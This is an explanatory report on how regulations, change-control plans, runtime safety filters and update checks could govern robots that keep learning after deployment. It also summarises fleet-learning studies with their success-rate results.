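UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) governs the controlled release of software updates to cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles. It defines software as "digital data and instruction", which is broad enough to include a neural network's weights. It defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including a change of settings.

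1. An approval authority assesses how the maker manages updates and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. It can check again at any time and can withdraw the certificate.
2. The authority, or a technical service acting for it, tests a vehicle of the type to confirm that the maker has put its documented measures into practice.
3. For each update, the maker identifies the old and new software versions, with checksums that expose any alteration, and works out which other systems interact with the one it is changing.
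4. The maker assesses whether the update affects the vehicle's approval. It has to consider whether entries in the approval documents need changing, whether the existing test results still cover the modified vehicle, and whether any changed function affects the approval.
5. If the update does affect the approval, the maker goes back to the authority before release.
6. The maker records the purpose of the update, the systems it may affect, whether it sought approval, and how and under what conditions the update can run. The record must also confirm that the update has passed verification and validation.
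7. The maker tells the vehicle's user what the update is for and what it changes. If installation on the move could be unsafe, the maker ensures that nobody can drive the vehicle until it finishes. Afterwards the user can find out whether the update succeeded.

The question about test results in step 4 is a legal version of the argument for freezing. Under the regulation, a change does not automatically make the old evidence useless, but the maker has to work out whether it still applies. This may take minutes for a new voice command, but with a retrained driving policy, often nobody will know until the maker repeats the tests.

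Regulation 156 gives only partial support to the strict form of the freezing view. It relies mainly on audits. VCA's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's vehicle approval authority, explains that makers submit their management systems for assessment and that the authority interviews the people involved. The authority doesn't examine every version, and the maker judges whether an update affects the approval. An automatic test suite could also provide the confirmation that an update has passed validation. The procedure therefore clearly requires a person to decide on a particular version only when the maker has to return to the authority.

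The definition of an update also leaves a gap, because a car that adjusted its own weights while driving would receive no package. It is unclear how the procedure would apply to such a car. According to UL, a testing and certification company, a maker must be able to restore the previous state if an update fails or is interrupted. This requirement does not protect against bad learning, because a policy can install correctly and then make the car drive worse.

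### UN Regulation 185 on automated driving

Regulation 156 governs every kind of update, from entertainment screens to brakes. In June 2026 the World Forum approved a regulation specifically for self-driving vehicles, UN Regulation 185. It was still legally a draft in December 2026. According to the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object. It therefore cannot be adopted before the end of January 2027, and even then it will not bind parties that have objected or chosen not to apply it yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the new rules would take effect in about a month, but the timetable in the treaty notice makes this impossible for Regulation 185.

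The regulation relies less on fixed examinations than older vehicle rules do. Japan's representative explained when presenting the draft that it depends more on the maker's safety management, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting from vehicles in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests (recorded with UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UN News reports that makers must also have an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system, show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and fit each vehicle with equipment that records safety data.

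UNECE's summaries of the regulation and of the accompanying guidance, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), give no separate rule for learning in use. The general duties would still matter for a retrained driving policy. A safety case describes a particular system and draws its evidence from simulations, track tests and road trials of it, so after retraining the maker would have to show that the safety case still holds. It seems to be largely up to the maker to justify how much of the testing to repeat, and up to the authority to question that choice.

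Monitoring helps find faults that tests have missed, but it provides evidence about a version only once that version is on the road, so it can't replace review before release. The rules may also change. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group responsible has asked for authority to draft amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029.

### The EU's category of "self-evolving" safety components

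None of these road vehicle rules apply to a robot arm in a warehouse. In the European Union, the arm will usually come under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027. Mahler (2024) explains in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that the word "robot" never appears in the regulation, but its definition of machinery covers most robots. The regulation excludes certain vehicles and household appliances, so it may not cover a robot for the home.

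The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) requires makers of six categories of higher-risk machinery to have each product assessed before sale by a notified body, an independent organization that checks whether products meet EU requirements. Two of the six categories concern learning. One is safety components that rely on machine learning to keep people safe and show fully or partly "self-evolving behaviour". The other is machinery with a learning system of this kind built in, where the assessment covers only that system.

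The category covers only machine-learning systems that perform a safety function. A camera system that learns to recognize people and stops the arm when someone comes near is therefore a candidate for outside assessment. The policy that packs the pouches is probably not, provided that a conventional scanner stops the arm. A maker could then retrain the packing policy every night without bringing it into this category, but would still have the general duty to assess risks. Mahler notes that this assessment must cover the machine's whole life, including how the maker intends its behaviour to evolve. The regulation thus allows learning after sale and does not require makers to freeze everything.

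It is disputed whether a model that learned before sale and is now frozen counts as "self-evolving". Intertek, a testing company, argues that the regulation's criterion is a system's capacity to adapt, regardless of when the learning took place, so a model with fixed weights may qualify if its training taught it to respond flexibly to new inputs. Mahler doesn't address frozen models directly, but treats the category as self-learning and describes the regulation as limiting self-learning to prevent unauthorized or unexpected behaviour. That fits a narrower view, that a component must keep changing after sale to qualify.

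The narrower view is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, since a frozen network may respond differently to different people but does not evolve. The broader view has a sensible purpose, because a trained network that decides when to stop a robot arm is hard to check even if it never learns anything more. Intertek sells assessment services and gains if more products need them, so its reading deserves some caution, though that doesn't make it wrong.

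The answer affects what makers gain by freezing. If the category covers only components that keep learning, a maker can avoid compulsory outside assessment by freezing the component before sale. If it also covers frozen models, the maker needs a notified body either way. A maker who relies on the narrower reading also risks an authority siding with Intertek.

### What a reviewer can examine

All these arrangements depend on somebody being able to judge a learned system. In the 2021 discussion, Russia's expert said it was impossible to verify the performance of AI systems. CLEPA's expert disputed the word "impossible" and pointed to statistical methods and to black-box testing, which means judging a system by its responses without looking inside. Nobody can read a robot policy's weights, so its reviewer likewise has to work from the intended scope, the training data and the test results.

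A reviewer of the update that taught the warehouse arm to handle limp pouches would begin with its scope: which products the arm will handle, how fast it will move, and whether people work within its reach. UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a draft on the risks of AI in vehicle safety systems, lists a badly defined intended use as one of those risks. Without a clear scope, no one can tell which tests are missing. The reviewer can also approve the update for a smaller scope than the maker wanted, such as only packing stations behind a fence.

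The reviewer would next check the training data. ITF's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from an intergovernmental transport organization, recommends that makers handle training data so that others can check it for bias, poor quality, and contamination by attackers or human error. For the pouch update, the reviewer could ask which warehouses the recordings came from and who marked the attempts as successes. Some marked successes may show the arm brushing a worker's sleeve on the way to the carton. The reviewer would have to rely on samples and summaries, but could choose the samples most likely to show problems, such as attempts with a person in view.

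The test results matter most because they concern the new version directly. The reviewer would want the old and new versions tested in the same trials, including trials with boxes and bottles that the update was not meant to affect. In June 2026, Canada's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) proposed adding regression and catastrophic forgetting to the UN draft's list of risks. A regression is the loss, after an update, of something the robot did correctly before. One cause is catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses an old ability while training on something new. A good average score can hide either, so the reviewer needs results for each task and each kind of situation.

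Tests can mislead in other ways. ITF warns that makers may tune a system to scenarios they know in advance, and recommends that authorities keep updating and randomizing the scenarios. Rare situations are harder to test because there is little data to build scenarios from. So a careful reviewer would also check what the trials left out, and might send the update back for a hundred trials in which a hand reaches into the carton.

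A serious weakness in the case for freezing is that reviewers may lack the methods and skills to assess each version. When Britain presented DfT's *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024) to the World Forum, its representative pointed out that several UN regulations require a safety assessment of vehicle functions, but no UN framework existed for assessing AI within them. UNECE's *AI*, a proposal from the following year, said that makers were presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, and that approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how the makers had developed it. The World Forum set up a group to write guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that its formal document is due in June 2027. ITF adds that the necessary skills are concentrated in private companies. A reviewer without those skills could only countersign the maker's conclusions,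 which would put a name on the record but add little safety.

### Slow reviews and ageing robots

Critics of freezing object that review is slow, and that robots can do harm while a finished correction waits for approval. Supporters can reply that some changes can be reviewed faster than others. Regulation 156 already requires only updates that affect the approval to go back to the authority. Regulators can also approve a plan for certain kinds of change in advance. If a fault is dangerous, the maker can often switch off the affected function or restrict the robot to a safer area while testing the repair.

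This reply is reasonable when the maker can tell which changes are minor. It is weaker when a retrained policy uses the same network for every task, because the maker can't easily limit the change to one task. The customer also loses the use of any function that is switched off, and a robot that supports a frail person may have no safe way to stop helping.

The other common objection is that a frozen robot grows outdated. The UNECE draft itself lists "concept drift" as a risk during use, meaning a change in the world that makes what a system learned less accurate, as when a city adopts a new kind of road sign. Supporters of freezing answer that each version is meant to be replaced during the machine's life. The maker can watch for falling performance, train a replacement on recent recordings and put it through review. The laundry and packing robots whose makers reported gains from fleet data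 got those gains through new versions of this kind. Everyday hardware drift also did little damage in simulations by Cui and colleagues.

Larger changes are harder to handle with frozen versions. In the same simulations, moving the camera hurt performance most, and a robot with a knocked camera can't wait for a quarterly release. A technician could remount the camera that afternoon, and the robot wouldn't need to learn anything. But if the customer has rearranged the packing station, there may be nothing to repair, and the robot will work badly until a new version arrives. Relying on new versions also assumes that the maker keeps producing them. If the company closes, its frozen robots will slowly become less suited to the homes and warehouses they work in as those places change, but a fleet that learned continuously through the company's server would stop learning too.

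## The case for automatic updates within fixed limits

People could also approve the limits on change and the update procedure once, then let robots update within those limits without approving each version. For the packing robot, the maker might decide that the policy may learn to grasp any product in the warehouse's catalogue, that the arm must slow down near people, and that every new version must pass a fixed set of tests. An update that improved the handling of limp pouches could then go out the same night, but one that let the robot use a box cutter would fall outside the limits and need human review.

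The main argument for allowing automatic updates within fixed limits is that a limit can be much easier to check than a learned policy. For example, an engineer can show that an arm with a speed limiter will stay below a certain speed whatever the network outputs. If the limits prevent every serious harm, it matters less that nobody has examined a particular version of the policy. The people who set the limits therefore have to identify the serious harms in advance and make sure that no update can weaken the limits.

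### Which updates a robot may accept

Nguyen and colleagues set out this idea formally in their survey of humanoids that improve after deployment. They describe a robot at any moment by its state, a list of the five parts that learning can change:

s = (π, Φ, M, W, B)

- π is the policy.
- Φ is perception, the software that turns sensor signals into an estimate of what is around the robot.
- M is memory, which includes stored skills, recordings and any learned model of how the world responds to the robot's actions.
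- W is the workflow, meaning how the robot divides a job into steps.
- B is the robot's record of its own body, including its shape, its calibration and the condition of its sensors and motors.

An "evolution operator", written E, uses recent experience, e, to turn the current state into the next one:

s_next = E(s, e)

The state stays fixed while the robot moves. E works on a slower cycle of hours to months, so there is always time for a check to stop an update before it affects a movement.

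Nguyen and colleagues score each period between updates roughly as

U − ρ₁D − ρ₂R

where U is the usefulness of the robot's work, D is the cost of changing faster than anyone can verify, R is the cost of losing old abilities, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ set how much those costs count. On its own, this score would let a large gain in usefulness outweigh the loss of an ability that protects people. The researchers therefore add a condition that no gain can outweigh. Every update must stay within an admissible region, C(s), which contains the changes that the robot may make from its present state.

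Five layers of protection set the limits on automatic updates. The first, a trust region, limits how far one update can change the robot, because people can detect and reverse small changes more easily. This limit can tighten when the robot's predictions are uncertain. After a technician fits a new gripper, for example, the trust region would allow only small corrections to grasping until the robot had some experience with it.

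The update then goes to a verification gate, which tests it in a physics simulator or a learned world model. Next, a monotonicity check rejects the update if it performs worse than the current version on any of a protected list of safety measures. For example, an update that improves packing is still rejected if it makes the robot stop less reliably when a hand reaches into the carton. An alignment check tests whether the robot's goals still match what its operators and users intend, which matters most if the robot generates its own practice tasks or rewards.

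The fifth layer, the human envelope, applies to the whole process. It lets people pause the learning, restore an earlier version, and exclude certain parts, such as a validated walking controller, from all updates. It is the only layer that people can still use after an update has taken effect.

The framework of Nguyen and colleagues also lets the settings of E change with experience, through an even slower process. This fits poorly with fixed limits, because people who approved a learning procedure in January might find in June that a different one was producing the updates. For the approval to remain meaningful, people have to review any change to the procedure.

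### What no humanoid yet protects

The monotonicity check is still a proposal. Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that explicitly prevents later updates from eroding safety-critical skills. The check is also hard to design because a robot has to forget some things, such as the old layout of a room that its owner has rearranged. Someone must decide which skills to protect, and the check would not cover any they overlook.

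A check on each update can also miss a slow decline. Suppose the packing robot stops for a reaching hand in 99% of trials when people first approve it, and the check tolerates a loss of 0.1 percentage points per update as measurement noise. After 50 updates, the rate could have fallen to 94% even though every update passed. The trust region has the same weakness, since many small steps can add up to a large change. The maker can avoid this by comparing each candidate with the version that people originally approved. But after enough learning, useful updates would exceed the permitted distance from that version. People would then have to review a new reference version, so fixed limits would make human review less frequent but not eliminate it.

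Nguyen and colleagues also find that current safeguards largely ignore changes to B, the robot's record of its own body. Earlier research identified four routes by which self-modifying software agents can become unsafe: their models, memories, tools and workflows. Because software agents have no bodies, that list omits physical changes such as worn joints or replaced grippers.

An error in B can undermine the other checks. If the sensor in a shoulder joint slips by two degrees, the hand at the end of an 0.8-metre arm is almost three centimetres from where the robot calculates it to be. A simulator that uses the same faulty record will approve movements that bring the real hand too close to someone. Nguyen and colleagues therefore warn that verification gets less reliable as the physical robot drifts away from its model. In their conclusion, they add that there is no accepted benchmark for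 whether a humanoid can keep improving while its surroundings and body change.

They suggest makers could turn safety standards into rules that a computer checks against each proposed update. The closest existing system they describe, ShieldAgent, checks the actions of other software agents and caught about nine in ten violations (90.1% recall). Such a check may be useful as one safeguard among several, but a robot that works near people could not rely on it alone.

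### Change plans that a regulator approves in advance

Medical regulation already has a procedure for approving future changes. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it applies to sell the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the maker doesn't need a new submission for each modification it covers. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), a law firm's commentary, describes such plans as particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve over time.

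At least one robot has such a plan. On 27 June, the FDA (2025) cleared a version of Maestro, a two-armed robot from the French company Moon Surgical that holds cameras and instruments during keyhole surgery. A feature called ScoPilot recognizes instruments in the video and, at the surgeon's command, moves the camera to follow one of them. The plan allows two changes. Moon can retrain the recognition model on new data to improve its accuracy on the instrument types already covered and to recognize more brands of them. It can also add one new type, the cautery hook, which surgeons use to cut tissue or seal it with heat. Each new version must go through the same verification and validation as the previously cleared instrument types, and perform equally well.

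Even so, Maestro does not update automatically. The robot can send its logs over Wi-Fi or 5G, but a Moon employee visits to install each new version of the model. The FDA also reminds the company in its letter that the quality rules for medical devices require makers to review and approve design changes even when no new submission is necessary. Under the plan, Moon does not need a new FDA review for each version, but people at the company still have to approve each one.

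The plan covers which instruments the robot recognizes and gives no general permission to learn new movements. That is much narrower than suggested by the company's chief strategy officer, who called the clearance "a pivotal moment for Physical AI", according to the trade publication Surgical Robotics Technology. Surgical robots do not routinely come with such a plan. The FDA (2025) cleared Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci SP on 2 December without one. There appears to be no public example of a regulator approving a robot whose movement policy retrains itself and updates over a network under such a plan.

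### The EU's rule on planned changes

The text of the European Union's AI Act goes further. Before selling an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk, a maker must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. According to the Act's text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a change to a system that continues to learn is not substantial if the maker determined and documented it at the time of the first assessment. Under the Commission's *Recital 128*, this includes systems "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", provided that the first assessment examined those changes.

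*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a European Union law of July 2026, changed when the Act's requirements apply and which robots they cover. The main requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay does not formally extend to Article 43, but that article has little practical effect until there are requirements to assess a system against.

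The same law moved machinery, which includes most industrial robots, out of the Act's main regime. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that only a few provisions still apply to high-risk AI in this group of products, and Article 43 is not one of them. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational risk organization EUROGIP, concludes that in principle makers will not need a separate AI Act assessment for their machines.

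The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, record-keeping and monitoring after sale. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Article 43 is not among the provisions that the Commission must carry over. However, the Machinery Regulation has its own definition of substantial modification, which excludes changes that the maker foresaw or planned, so a warehouse robot might still benefit from a similar rule. It is not yet clear how regulators will apply that definition to a policy that retrains every night.

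The AI Act's rule still matters for medical robots, because the 2026 law removed only machinery from the main regime. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, includes a medical device used with other AI systems among its case studies of substantial modification.

Both the American and the European approach work best when the maker can describe a change before making it. Moon could name the cautery hook, but a company that retrains one policy on everything its fleet did last week doesn't yet know what will change. It could describe the tests that each version must pass and the speeds and places that stay off limits. A regulator would then have to decide whether setting bounds on an unknown change counts as determining it in advance. That is difficult to argue, because under Recital 128 somebody should have assessed the change itself at the start.

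### A safety layer outside the learned policy

Tests and plans control which version reaches the robot. While the robot is moving, a runtime safety layer limits or overrides the policy's movements. This layer is a separate part of the robot that the learning process cannot alter. Maestro has simple protections of this sort, including limits on the speed, acceleration and torque of its arms.

One form of safety layer switches to a different controller. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed a design called Simplex so that engineers could upgrade a control system's software while the system was running. A complex, high-performing controller normally runs the machine, with a simple, thoroughly checked controller as a backup. A monitor hands control to the simple controller if the complex one brings the machine near a dangerous condition. On a learning robot, the policy would be the complex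 controller, and the simple one might only brake.

The monitor has to act while the trusted controller can still prevent harm. Suppose a robot is moving towards a person at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It travels 0.1 metres before it brakes and another 0.25 metres while braking. To stop the robot half a metre from the person, the trusted controller has to take over when the robot is still at least 0.85 metres away.

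Switching is abrupt, and a robot that keeps handing over to its brakes gets little done. The other common form of safety layer is a filter that changes the policy's movements as little as possible. It relies on a number called h, which measures how much safety margin is left. For keeping a distance from a person,

h = distance to the person − minimum distance

The filter then solves a small problem many times a second:

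choose the movement closest to the one the policy asked for, such that dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and it is negative when the robot approaches. The constant α sets how quickly the robot may use up the remaining margin. Engineers call h a control barrier function.

Suppose a person is standing still 1.5 metres from the robot, the minimum distance is 0.5 metres, and α is 1 per second. The margin is 1 metre. If the robot approaches at speed v, dh/dt is −v, so the condition becomes −v ≥ −1, which means that v can be at most 1 metre per second. If the policy asks for 1.8 metres per second, the filter reduces it to 1. If the policy asks for 0.6, the filter leaves it alone. It also leaves sideways movement alone, since moving sideways doesn't use up the margin. The cap falls as the robot gets closer:

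| Distance to the person | Margin h | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

Even if the policy always commands top speed, the margin shrinks more and more slowly and never reaches zero. In this example, the robot is 0.87 metres from the person after one second and 0.55 metres away after three. A larger α lets the robot work faster but requires better brakes. With α at 2, the robot could start its approach at 2 metres per second, but would have to brake four times as hard to stay under the falling speed cap.

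This calculation does not use the policy's weights, so the cap is the same for versions 12 and 13. It would also be the same for a version that an attacker had corrupted, provided that the filter and its sensors kept working. The best argument for letting updates go out without individual review is that, for this hazard, the evidence about the filter stays valid when the policy changes.

That argument holds only while the filter stays outside the learned system. Some methods that Nguyen and colleagues describe put the protection inside it. In one, engineers included the barrier condition in the training of a Unitree G1 humanoid, which then climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without a separate filter. The protection is then part of the weights, so a later update could change it. Another method learns the barrier function itself from data as the robot works.

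Nguyen and colleagues favour learned safety boundaries, because a boundary fixed at the factory may no longer suit a worn robot or a rearranged room. They have a point, but a limit that learning can change is no longer fixed. A maker could compromise by letting the robot widen its safety margins automatically and requiring a person's approval before it narrows them. The robot would gradually become less useful between reviews, though, if its margins only widened.

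### Hazards that the layer cannot measure

The filter in the example checks only the distance to a person. It would let the robot leave a heavy carton on the edge of a shelf, because nothing comes close to anyone until the carton falls. It would also treat a cup of boiling water like a cup of cold water. Such hazards depend on what an object is and where it is placed, so they are difficult to express as a safety margin. Supporters of fixed limits can reply that the maker can restrict the robot's tools, loads and work area as well as its speed. A few such restrictions may cover most of the danger in a warehouse, but a kitchen robot that may not touch anything hot, sharp or heavy could do little useful work.

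Even when the layer can measure a hazard, it may be unable to control it. If the person in the example walks towards the robot at 1.2 metres per second, the highest permitted approach speed becomes 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 metres per second, so the robot has to back away. If a wall behind it prevents this, no movement satisfies the condition.

The filter also depends on accurate sensors. If a sensor places a person 0.3 metres too far away, the filter will let the robot come within 0.2 metres instead of 0.5. If a stack of boxes hides the person, the filter imposes no limit. A common remedy is to add the largest likely error to the minimum distance, but this slows the robot and doesn't help when a person is hidden. If learning can change the perception software, the policy and the filter should not share it, because an update meant to improve grasping could also alter how well the robot detects people.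 Maestro has duplicate position sensors on its motorized joints, a precaution that would also reveal the slipped shoulder sensor described earlier.

Commercial safety layers of this kind already exist for robot arms. In February, Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its MR-1 arm had been certified under two international safety standards. The arm can move at up to 10 metres per second, and the company describes it as the first high-speed industrial arm certified for use without a fence. Built-in sensors detect objects within range, and the arm adjusts its speed when something approaches. All its safety functions meet Performance Level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

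That figure measures how reliably the safety functions work and doesn't cover hazards they were never meant to detect. Mantis presents the technology as a foundation for safe humanoids and AI robots in general. The sensing might transfer to a humanoid, but the MR-1 is a fixed arm, which can deal with almost any emergency by stopping.

### Robots that fall when they stop

When Maestro detects a fault, its brakes lock the arms in place. Most industrial safety likewise assumes that a machine without power is safe. But a walking robot has to keep moving its legs to stay upright, so an emergency stop that cuts the power can make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

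The trusted controller in a humanoid therefore has to balance the robot, which makes it much more complicated than a brake and harder to check. Nguyen and colleagues suggest keeping a validated walking controller out of reach of updates while other parts of the robot learn. In a partly comparable system they describe, a simple, readable planner chose where a G1 should put its feet, and learned components adjusted those choices and carried out the steps. The robot crossed a beam 20 centimetres wide twenty times without a failure. This supports building learned skills around a component that engineers can understand, though twenty crossings are far too few to show that the robot will rarely fall. The parts also affect one another. An update that teaches the arms to swing heavier boxes changes the forces that the unchanged walking controller has to balance.

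Some falls will happen anyway, and a system called SafeFall is designed to reduce the damage. A small network predicts when a fall is unavoidable, and a separate learned policy then takes over to spread the impact and shield the robot's vulnerable parts. Its developers tested it by pulling over a full-size humanoid with ropes. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the system limits damage to the robot, so it does little to protect a toddler standing where the robot lands.

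Safety standards for such machines are still being written. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports on work on ISO 25785-1, an international standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade group, said the industry could not easily agree on what counts as a humanoid. The drafters therefore chose to cover any such robot that may fall over when it loses power, including four-legged ones. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part and aim to publish the standard in about May 2028. Because it is for industrial robots, it would not cover a humanoid that irons shirts in someone's home.

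China is moving faster and covering more topics. In August its industry ministry proposed setting at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, including some for testing and safety governance, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The draft also calls for a unique identifier for each robot, which could help investigators find which machines received a bad update. By October China's market regulator had approved six national standards for humanoids, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). One covers how humanoids perceive their surroundings, which matters here because a safety filter needs accurate measurements to work well.

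Meanwhile, makers have little research to build on. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, and fewer with cybersecurity or standards. A robot that updates itself over a network needs physical safety, cybersecurity and standards, since an attacker who can change the safety layer can remove the limits. Nguyen and colleagues add that existing robot safety standards are written for fixed, certified behaviour and give no clear way to recertify a machine as it changes.

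Franklin advises companies to plan a humanoid's safety architecture and certification together from the start of development. This is especially important for a maker that wants to rely on fixed limits. If one network controls the arms, the legs and the response to people, there is no separate walking controller to leave unchanged while the rest of the robot learns, so the maker may have to redesign the robot before it can learn safely.

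## What robots gain from learning in use, and what waiting for review costs

The benefit lost while waiting for review depends on how much the robots have learned and how long the review takes. The best evidence on learning comes from *Learning from Fleet Experience*, an October 2026 study of up to 96 robots by Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI. The researchers call their form of fleet learning Collective Experience Learning.

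### How a failure points to a useful success

The training program matches the moments before a failure, such as the dropped pouch described earlier, to similar stretches of successful attempts, then trains more on those stretches. It copies movements only from the successful attempts.

To find the matches, the program turns each frame into a list of numbers describing the camera images and joint positions. It leaves out the last third of a second of the failed attempt because that part may show only what happened after the mistake. Each one-frame step in the failure can match a step of one or two frames in the success, so the two sequences can differ in pace. The program keeps the ten closest matches, each from a different attempt, and adds a second of recording before and after each one.

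Every short run of movements in the store has a priority, w, and the program picks training examples in proportion to it. After each failure,

new w = 0.88 × old w + the fraction of the run that lies inside a matching stretch

A new recording starts with a priority of 0.5. If it lies wholly inside a match, its priority rises to 0.44 + 1 = 1.44, while an unmatched recording drops to 0.44. The program is then about three times as likely to train on the matched recording. Repeated matches build up priority, and the effect of old matches fades.

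With 16 robots learning to pack phones, the full method raised the policy's success rate from 79.2% to 86.7%. When the researchers switched off the matching and trained on all successes equally, the rate fell to 64.2%, so copying the robots' own successes without selecting among them made the policy worse.

### Results on five tasks

After people had trained a starting policy for each task, a fleet practised that task for seven or eight hours without human corrections. The researchers tested each resulting policy in 120 trials, 60 on each of two robots that had supplied no training data. The table shows the results for the largest fleet on each task. The last column gives the success rate of six people who steered robots through the same tasks by remote control, with 20 attempts each.

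| Task | Robots learning | Before | After | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Plugging in a charger and putting the phone away | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |
| Mean | | 81.0% | 97.3% | 80.7% |

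The average failure rate fell from 19.0% to 2.7%, a large gain for a day's practice. The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks, because the human operators had to steer two robot arms remotely, which is difficult, and their results varied widely. On phone packing, one operator succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts and two others succeeded in 19 each. The figures don't show how the robots compare with a person packing a phone by hand.

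People also marked outcomes, reset scenes and watched for danger throughout, including during the 96-robot run, which produced 9,834 attempts in one day. A household robot's owner is unlikely to provide that kind of help. Each policy also learned only one task, on one model of robot, so the study does not show whether such gains would continue over months of work on different tasks.

### When learning made the policy worse

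Small fleets often ended up with a worse policy than they started with. The phone-packing results show the pattern most clearly:

| Robots learning | Success at packing a phone |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 79.2% |
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

Training with eight robots also lowered the success rate for stool assembly from 81.7% to 75.0%. The researchers suggest that small fleets may collect too few kinds of success to match the failures they meet. Every robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also had more recordings, and the experiment can't separate the effect of more robots from the effect of more data.

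If a company had eight packing robots, each doing 100 tasks a day, releasing the eight-robot policy without testing it would raise failures from about 167 a day to about 233. A before-and-after test would prevent this, so holding back an update can preserve usefulness as well as safety.

*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what robots gain from learning in use. In its system, ROBO-COP, a language model plans each task and chooses between scripted movements and a learned policy. ROBO-COP tries out each retrained policy during ordinary work, with the old one as a fallback, and keeps the new one only if it passes an automatic check. On ten simulated tasks, average success was 64.8% with a frozen policy, 65.8% with scheduled retraining and no check, and 73.8% with ROBO-COP. The check rejected 5 of 12 retrained policies.

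ROBO-COP's advantage comes partly from choosing when to retrain and partly from checking updates before adopting them. On one task with a real robot, ROBO-COP had decided not to retrain. When the researchers forced an update and released it unchecked, success fell from 40% to 20%, though this was a drop of only eight successes to four in 20 trials. No person approved these updates, so the experiment supports checking updates before adoption but doesn't show that a human has to check them.

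### Whether the gain depends on fast updates

*Learning from Fleet Experience* tested the finished policy on robots that had taken no part in the learning. A maker could let a supervised fleet learn for a day, freeze the result, review it and then send it to customers, whose robots would be in much the same position. The improvement comes from recordings of robots at work, which a reviewed update can also use, so on this account review only delays a good update.

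Supporters of continuous learning can object that fast updates improve the learning itself, because robots practise with the latest policy and reveal its current mistakes. The study's comparison with an offline method is weak evidence either way. One offline round of RECAP averaged 85.8%, against 97.3% for Collective Experience Learning, but RECAP also used human corrections, a different training method and far less new data. For phone packing, it had 458 new attempts, less than a twentieth of what the 96 robots produced in a day.

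A more informative test varied the update interval for 16 robots packing phones. Sending out a new policy every 500 training steps gave 86.7% success. Waiting 1,500 steps lowered success to 80.0%, and updating every 100 steps lowered it even further, to 75.0%. The researchers suggest that very frequent updates leave too little experience from each version of the policy.

*SOP* offers the closest comparison of continuous and offline learning. It tested two learning methods, RECAP and one based on human corrections, in both continuous and offline versions. The continuous versions succeeded more often at restocking groceries, folding laundry and assembling boxes, and typically completed about twice as many attempts per hour. This suggests that the timing of updates matters, although offline RECAP had only two rounds of training, so the number of updates differed as well as their speed.

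People need to review only the version that the maker wants to release. Reviewing every intermediate version would probably slow the learning and might reduce the final gain. The learning that leads up to a release can be quick. In *SOP*, four robots reached 80% success at restocking after 72 minutes, while a single robot took 174 minutes. A maker can run such sessions on its own premises, with staff ready to stop the robots.

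The weakness of this arrangement is that the maker's premises differ from customers' kitchens. Customers' robots can send in recordings of what they encounter, but those recordings show the released policy's mistakes, and the policy in training may make different ones.

Training in batches can still work well. *F4R* (2026) deployed a policy, retrained it on its failures and repeated the cycle, raising average success on two tasks from 62.5% to 92.5%. After the first cycle, success at putting fruit in a basket had risen from 65% to 100%, but success at putting a cup on a coaster had fallen from 60% to 50%, a loss that the higher average would have hidden. The second cycle raised success on the cup task to 90%.

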